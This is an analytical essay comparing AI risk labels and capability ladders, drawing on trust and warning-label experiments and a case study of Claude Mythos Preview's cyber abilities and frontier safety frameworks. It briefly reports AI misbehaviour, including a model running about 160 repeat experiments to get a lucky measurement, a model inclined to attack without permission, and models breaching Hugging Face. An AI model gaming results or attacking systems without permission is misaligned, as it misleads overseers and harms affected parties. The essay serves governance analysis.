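In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested how much the name of a decision-making system affects how people judge it. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each rated one of ten terms without any other information. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than an "automated system" and more competent than a "decision support system". The term explained 18% of the variation in ratings of competence and 14% of the variation in ratings of controllability. But when participants compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference.

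In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a system either assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated an employee's phone calls. The stories differed only in the task and the term used for the system. The task affected trust more than the term did. Average trust on a seven-point scale ranged from 4.60 to 5.28, depending on the term, when the system assigned work, and from 2.48 to 3.67 when it evaluated employees.

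No term was reassuring for every task. Of the terms tested, "sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust for evaluating employees and the least for assigning work. The choice of term could also change a study's conclusion. An earlier study had found no significant difference between people's trust in a human manager and in an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues would have confirmed this result if they had tested only "computer program", and contradicted it if they had tested only "artificial intelligence".

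These experiments measured opinions, not behaviour, and the participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues suggest that details such as an accuracy rate might weaken the effect. If so, a label such as "limited risk" should influence people who have read only the label more than people who have read the system card.

### Warnings on chatbots

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the banner above the chat varied. Some people saw no banner, some read only that the chatbot was AI, and others read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", with or without an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

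The plain statement that the chatbot was AI, which is close to what the EU's "limited risk" tier requires of many chatbots, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. If one person were picked at random from the group with no banner and one from a group with a strong warning, the person with no banner would trust the chatbot more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

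The warnings did not reliably change whether people thought they had been in the right or intended to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a false sense of protection. The contrast between the warnings' effects on people's views of the chatbot and of their own conduct is a little less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 drop in how objective they thought the chatbot was. The margins of error also allow for a reduction in that belief of about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect that would matter. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

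More specific information about risks seems to change people's judgements more. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" disclaimer. The others first read cards that explained particular risks and gave examples. Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

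The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. They reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a web search when the task was answering medical questions, but not when it was emotional companionship. The EU's tiers also have a gap around companionship. Because the cards gave people new facts, the experiment tested the effect of teaching as much as the effect of labelling.

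*Safety Nudges* (2026) reports almost the opposite result. Reminders about risk during a conversation made people doubt the accuracy of the chatbot's answers more, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. One participant still trusted chatbots but had become more aware of when an answer needed checking. Asking people how much they trust AI is therefore a poor way to measure a label's effect, because their trust can fall without reducing the chatbot's influence on them, and they can start checking its answers more carefully while trusting it as much as before.

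### Seals and levels

Studies disagree on whether certification marks increase trust in AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a simple label for trustworthy AI increased people's trust and their intention to use the system. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect, though they did increase trust among people who trusted the issuing institution. If the same applies to capability ladders, a rating from OpenAI or Anthropic will do little to reassure someone who distrusts the company, however carefully it tested the model.

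Another possible explanation is a "trust tipping point", which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) takes from earlier research. The idea is that a label can increase trust in a system that seems fairly untrustworthy, but has no effect once the system seems trustworthy enough. Certification may also make people less vigilant. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a certificate had this effect and raised people's trust before they had used the system.

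Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, came closest to testing a ladder. Pfeuffer asked 102 people about imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants labelled as having low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. With each higher level, trust rose, anxiety fell and people were willing to pay more. They trusted unlabelled products about as much as those labelled intermediate. People therefore seem to assume that an unrated product is average, so a company with a poor product would have little reason to volunteer a rating.

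Each participant in Pfeuffer's experiment saw all three levels, which made the differences easy to notice. The labels were also informative, since a product with better data security deserves more trust. The experiment shows that people can read an ordered scale and respond sensibly to it, but it can't show whether a level would mislead someone who already had the facts.

### Borders as barriers

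Evidence from other fields suggests how that might happen, though only by analogy. In *Border Bias* (2010), the psychologists Arul and Himanshu Mishra report that people underestimate the danger from a disaster that spreads from another state, but not from one that starts equally far away in their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Border Bias*, an article for general readers, the volunteers came from 32 American states and imagined building a mountain home. Darkening the state line on the map, which gave people no information about the disaster, made them feel even safer, as Marginal Revolution's *Run for the Border* (2010) notes.

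The Mishras attribute this to how people sort things into categories. Places in the same category seem closer together than they are, and a boundary between categories seems like a physical barrier. People tend to think of Olympia and Spokane as close because both are in Washington State, although Olympia is much nearer to Portland, Oregon.

If people think about AI ladders in the same way, they will overestimate the difference between a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP and one just above it. They will also underestimate the difference between two models above the line, even if one took 40 times as much compute as the other. Risk matrices leave out this information by design, but here the error would be in people's judgement, so they could make it even with the exact figures in front of them.

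The border effect may be fragile, however. Bourget, Carlson and colleagues (2017), in a conference poster titled *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, report that it disappeared when they analysed people's answers on a continuous scale instead of as one of two options. This is a reason for caution about the whole idea, but it might also mean that boundaries matter mainly when people have to make a yes-or-no decision, as officials often do.

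### The hurricane scale

Hurricane warnings are a closer analogy, because the public already uses a numbered ladder to judge danger. The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed alone. But storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, causes 49% of deaths from American hurricanes and rain causes 27%, compared with 8% for wind. Hurricane Katrina, a category 3 storm, killed more than 1,800 people, mostly because of flooding.

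A low or falling category can lead people to think they are safe. As Hurricane Florence approached the Carolinas in 2018, forecasters downgraded it to below "major". Many people then stopped evacuating and some went home, according to the University of South Florida, whose researchers helped to develop an alternative scale. Florence went on to cause severe floods and 55 deaths. Because this is an account of one storm rather than an experiment, it can't show how many people would have stayed anyway.

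Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, gave 4,000 residents of American coastal states warnings about ten invented hurricanes. Everyone saw the same wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall, but half saw the Saffir-Simpson category and half saw the category from a new scale. The new scale rates wind, surge and rain separately, then combines them into an overall category that is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.

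| Invented hurricane | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson category | New category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nu | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Phi | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tau | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw the new scale correctly identified the main hazard for 3.7 of the ten storms on average, compared with 1.3 for the others. They could often find the answer by picking the hazard with the highest number, so the difference is less impressive than it looks. When the new category was at least two higher than the old one, as with Nu and Phi, people who saw the new scale rated their intention to evacuate at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for the others. They were also slightly more likely to plan to use sandbags, but that result was inconclusive.

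Mol and colleagues expected no difference for storms like Tau, which have the same overall category on both scales, but the average intention to evacuate was 2.7 with the new scale and 3.1 with the old one. They suggest that eight feet of surge sounds frightening until people read that it is "only" category 2. This drop was about twice as large as the rise for the more dangerous storms, although intentions for those storms were already near the maximum and had little room to rise.

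The results support giving AI models a separate rating for each kind of danger, as OpenAI does, because separate ratings helped people in the experiments see where the danger was. They also suggest that a developer that rates a model as low in one area may reassure readers more than it would by giving only the test results. That could be a mistake or an improvement, depending on whether the results were alarming. The analogy has limits, since people have known the hurricane scale for decades and were deciding whether to leave home, not which safeguards a company should use.

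### An experiment on an AI ladder

The main AI experiments recruited ordinary users, so they provide little evidence about the officials and engineers who choose safeguards. Langer and colleagues raise the possibility that computer scientists would react less to a change of term, because they know people use some of the terms interchangeably. But they might react more, because they know the technical differences.

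A good experiment would include both groups and give everyone the same description of an invented model, with its test results, number of users, access to tools and existing safeguards. It would randomly assign the model's rung. However, a rung normally carries information, so someone who sees "level 4" may reasonably assume that the testers knew something that isn't in the description, and ask for more safeguards.

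Moving the threshold instead of changing the model would largely solve this. All participants would read that the model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Half would read that the top class begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the model, and the other half that it begins at 10²⁶, which excludes it. Both thresholds exist in real laws. Participants might still guess that lawmakers had a good reason for choosing the threshold, so the experimenters should tell them that the regulator chose it for administrative convenience.

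Each participant would then choose from a priced list of safeguards, such as outside testing, stronger security or a delay before release. This would measure a decision, unlike ratings of trust. Some participants should see only the rung and a one-sentence summary, to test whether a full description weakens the label's effect.

The same method could test for the border effect. Participants would divide 100 hours of inspection among three models, A, B and C, whose training compute rises in equal steps. The threshold would fall between A and B for half of the participants and between B and C for the other half. Both groups would divide the hours the same way if they judged only the facts, but if categories distorted their judgement, each group would show a larger difference in hours between the two models its threshold separates.

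An experiment with two groups would need about 700 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest that Ibrahim and colleagues considered important. Researchers could easily recruit that many online volunteers, but probably not that many officials. With 80 officials in each group, they could reliably detect only an effect at least about as large as that of Zhou's risk cards, so finding no difference would not prove that officials ignore labels.

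## One model placed on every ladder

Labels may matter most to people who know little else about a system, so it matters a lot which ladder they consult. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because Anthropic documented its main danger, its skill at breaking into software, in detail. The company withheld the model from general release in April 2026 largely because of that skill. The system card from that month has enough information to place the model on most ladders by each ladder's own rules, although several placements are inferences and one depends on a figure that Anthropic hasn't published.

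### The evidence from April 2026

With agent software and very little human steering, the model found previously unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source programs, and it often turned them into working demonstration attacks. It solved all 35 hacking exercises that Anthropic took from Cybench, a public test, in each of ten attempts. It scored 83% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software from a short description, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

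But the simulated networks lacked many of the defences of real ones. The model failed to complete a simulation of operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, the model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and the test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections. The outside testers' results are a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could process.

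### Where the model belongs

| Ladder | Rung | Basis | Would the rung alone reveal the cyber danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types | Limited memory | Inferred | No |
| Driving levels | None, since it isn't a driving feature | Documented | No |
| Agent autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | 4 or 5 in some tests | Inferred; unknown for customers | No |
| AGI levels | Probably Competent AGI (2) | Inferred; no benchmark exists | No |
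| OpenAI's stages | Agents (3), arguably Innovators (4) | Inferred | No |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings | High, possibly Critical | Inferred from documented tests | Yes |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Misalignment threshold applies; known biological and chemical weapons unclear; other two not crossed | Documented | No |
| EU use tiers | Probably minimal risk for a tool that checks code | Inferred | No |
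| Compute thresholds | Almost certainly above 10²⁵ FLOP, probably above 10²⁶ | Inferred; compute unknown | Only indirectly |

Only OpenAI's ratings would clearly warn a reader about the danger that kept the model off the market, and Anthropic doesn't use them.

The model's autonomy level depends on the setting. In tests with minimal steering, people were observers or at most approvers. Anthropic's staff gave the model more access and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models, because it was more reliable. It is unknown how closely the outside partners supervised it.

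The AGI level is a rough guess. In a test of predicting how biological sequences behave, the model did better than 90% of the human participants, which would count as Expert performance if they were typical of skilled adults. But one user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, even after asking it to check its facts. During another job, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Morris and colleagues expect a general system to know the limits of its abilities, and the model did badly at this in both cases. Someone could reasonably choose Emerging or Expert instead, but a reader would learn nothing about hacking from any of the three levels.

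On OpenAI's stages, the model is at least an agent because it acts through tools. It might also be an "innovator", since it rediscovered four of the five main ideas behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 found two. However, Anthropic followed up early claims from its staff that the model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought.

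### Would OpenAI have called it Critical?

The model meets OpenAI's definition of High, which includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical is harder to judge because it requires working attacks on "many" well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, which is close to the definition. But Anthropic doesn't say in the system card's cybersecurity chapter how many of those targets had all their usual defences. The model's failure to escape an up-to-date sandbox also counts against a Critical rating.

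GPT-6 Astra received its Critical rating on similar evidence, and OpenAI had tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule that rating out. If OpenAI had followed the same practice with Mythos Preview, it would probably have tightened its controls in April.

### What the EU's rules would add

Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity work. A tool that checks code for flaws doesn't appear to be a listed high-risk use, so it would probably be "minimal risk", even though it would run on a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

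Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's training data in general terms but does not disclose the number of parameters, tokens or chips, so outsiders cannot calculate the training compute. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model from a year earlier, was above 10²⁶ FLOP. Mythos Preview probably used more, though better algorithms could have reduced the amount.

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the duties attached to this vague label cover hacking. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Outside groups tested Mythos Preview for exactly these four. A vague legal class can evidently lead to specific tests, although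 Anthropic might have arranged the same ones anyway.

### The ladders compared

| Ladder | What it sorts | Criterion | Does higher mean more dangerous? | Who assigns it, and can others check? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types | AI systems | What the system keeps track of | No | Anyone; authors disagree | Nothing |
| Driving levels | Driving features | Who should do which part of the driving | No | Manufacturer; its intention is hard to check | Crash-reporting duties |
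| Agent autonomy | Agents in use | How much people leave to the agent | Often, other things being equal | Developers and researchers; they need inside information | Very little so far |
| AGI levels and OpenAI's stages | Models or systems | Performance on most tasks, or kind of work | Loosely | Anyone; no agreed test | Nothing now, though contract rights once did |
| OpenAI's ratings | Models, by area | Particular dangerous abilities | Yes, before safeguards | OpenAI; others depend on what it publishes | Safeguards, and sometimes a halt |
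| Anthropic's thresholds | Models, by danger | Particular abilities and ways of using the model | Yes, before safeguards | Anthropic, with some outside review | A written argument about risk |
| EU use tiers | Uses | Intended purpose | Roughly, in lawmakers' judgement | Provider; authorities can overrule it | Legal duties or a ban |
| Compute thresholds | General-purpose models | Arithmetic used in training | Weakly | Developer; others need its records | Testing, reports or published plans |

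OpenAI's ratings track dangerous capabilities best, and Anthropic's thresholds work similarly for the dangers they cover. Compute thresholds are much cruder and are useful mainly as a filter.

The four types, the driving levels and OpenAI's stages were not designed to measure danger, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing it. Lawmakers did design the EU's use tiers to reflect risk, but mainly the risk from a product used as its maker intended. The risk that a model could help a criminal who misuses it falls under the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models.

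### Which errors recur

| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rating too low | Nudification apps and companion chatbots as "limited risk"; an agent whose autonomy level doesn't change when it gets live passwords; a general model with one dangerous skill; small distilled models below the compute line; automated driving systems that companies reported as level 2 |
| Rating too high | Level 2 systems that companies reported as automated; an old model that is still above 10²⁵ FLOP; possibly Astra's biology rating |
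| Propensity left out | Astra rated above GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was more inclined to attack without permission |
| Out of date | Theory of mind as something that doesn't exist yet; misalignment as a risk that arrives with Exceptional AGI |
| Wrong thing classified | A general chatbot that an employer uses to rank applicants; employees who classified a system by its possible misuse instead of its purpose |

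The most common error is a rating that is too low, and it occurs on very different kinds of ladder. It usually happens because the criterion leaves out something important, such as one unusual skill, access to a live system or a use that lawmakers hadn't considered. Better testing against the same criterion wouldn't fix most of these cases.

These cases can't show how common each error is, because people are much more likely to write about a dangerous product with a reassuring label than about a harmless one that went through unnecessary tests.

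### How companies draw the line for cyberattacks

METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The thresholds for cyberattacks vary so much that Mythos Preview would cross some but not others.

| Company | What a model at the threshold can do | Does Mythos Preview meet it? |
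|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Probably |
| Meta (one of several) | Take over a fully patched, well-protected corporate network automatically | Not shown |
| Magic (one of several) | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws by at least ten times | Unknown without cost figures |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Unclear from model tests alone |

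A phrase such as "critical threshold" has no common meaning across the industry. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical, while Google DeepMind has a single level for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. Because a model could reach the critical level between full assessments, the company also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to give warning before that happens. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe dangers. The tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a model's ability to evade human control, but not cyberattacks.

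A Critical Capability Level triggers recommended security measures and a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The level alone doesn't determine whether Google can release a model, because Google also considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and what comparable models are already available.

Comparing a model with other companies' models can hide the risk they create together. If five companies release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk because of the other four, even if the five together have made attacks much easier. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the tracked levels an improvement but notes that the company still relies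 on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

### The case for ladders

A ladder gives people a short rating they can act on. Few customers or officials will read a system card of more than 200 pages, but they can remember that a model is rated Critical for cybersecurity and ask what its developer has done about it. In law, a fixed threshold also lets companies know what their duties are. These benefits remain even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is.

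The strongest argument for ladders is that they can commit developers in advance. OpenAI wrote its current definition of Critical 16 months before Astra came close to it, when no particular launch depended on the wording. The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly has tiers for the Code's four risks.

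The events of August 2026 suggest that such commitments have some effect. After its models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, a step that needed no threshold. But once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended required monitoring from training and tests to all use of Astra with tools. The threshold therefore seems to have added precautions, although the breach had already made the company more cautious.

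Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without any such commitment, so outsiders would have no rule to appeal to if it chose differently next time.

### Alternatives and their costs

A capability profile would list a model's abilities separately, as Morris and colleagues recommend for model documentation. A profile of Mythos Preview could show that the model can take over weakly defended networks but hasn't completed an attack on a simulated industrial one. Someone who manages a factory's computers would learn much more from that than from the label "Competent AGI".

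Profiles are hard to maintain, though, because models become too capable for the tests. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative because its model got a perfect score. The company also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general capability, but so few were hard enough for Mythos Preview that the model's score had a wide margin of error. Readers also need to know which results should worry them, and marking those results in a profile means setting thresholds again.

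An explicit risk estimate would combine capability with the other parts of risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour, much as a skilled mountain guide may endanger clients more than a novice by leading them up harder climbs. Suppose a new model fails one-fifth as often per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks and each failure does three times as much damage. Expected harm is then 0.2 × 10 × 3 = 6 times as high, which neither a capability rating nor a score for good behaviour would show.

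Believable numbers are hard to get. Suppose two experts agree that a major cyberattack would cost $50 billion, but one puts the yearly chance that a model enables it at 0.1% and the other at 5%. Their estimates of expected damage are $50 million and $2.5 billion a year. Knowing that they disagree only about the probability is useful, but a law that depended on the estimate would give every developer a reason to hire the more optimistic expert.

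Structured safety arguments can deal with evidence that doesn't reduce to a number, as in Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of AI progress. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average, which might suggest that the company had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic argued that progress also depends on computing power, and estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace.

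That reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic attributed the model's unusually large improvement to human research but withheld details of that research, although it gave outside reviewers more information. It based its view that the model couldn't replace its researchers mainly on its experience of using the model, as interpreted by its own Responsible Scaling Officer.

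Google DeepMind's combination of thresholds and safety cases is a sensible compromise, because it requires a laborious safety case only for models that seem dangerous enough to need one. But it works only if the thresholds cover the right dangers. Anthropic's April thresholds don't cover hacking, so a company that copied them could require an excellent safety case for every threshold without requiring one about hacking.
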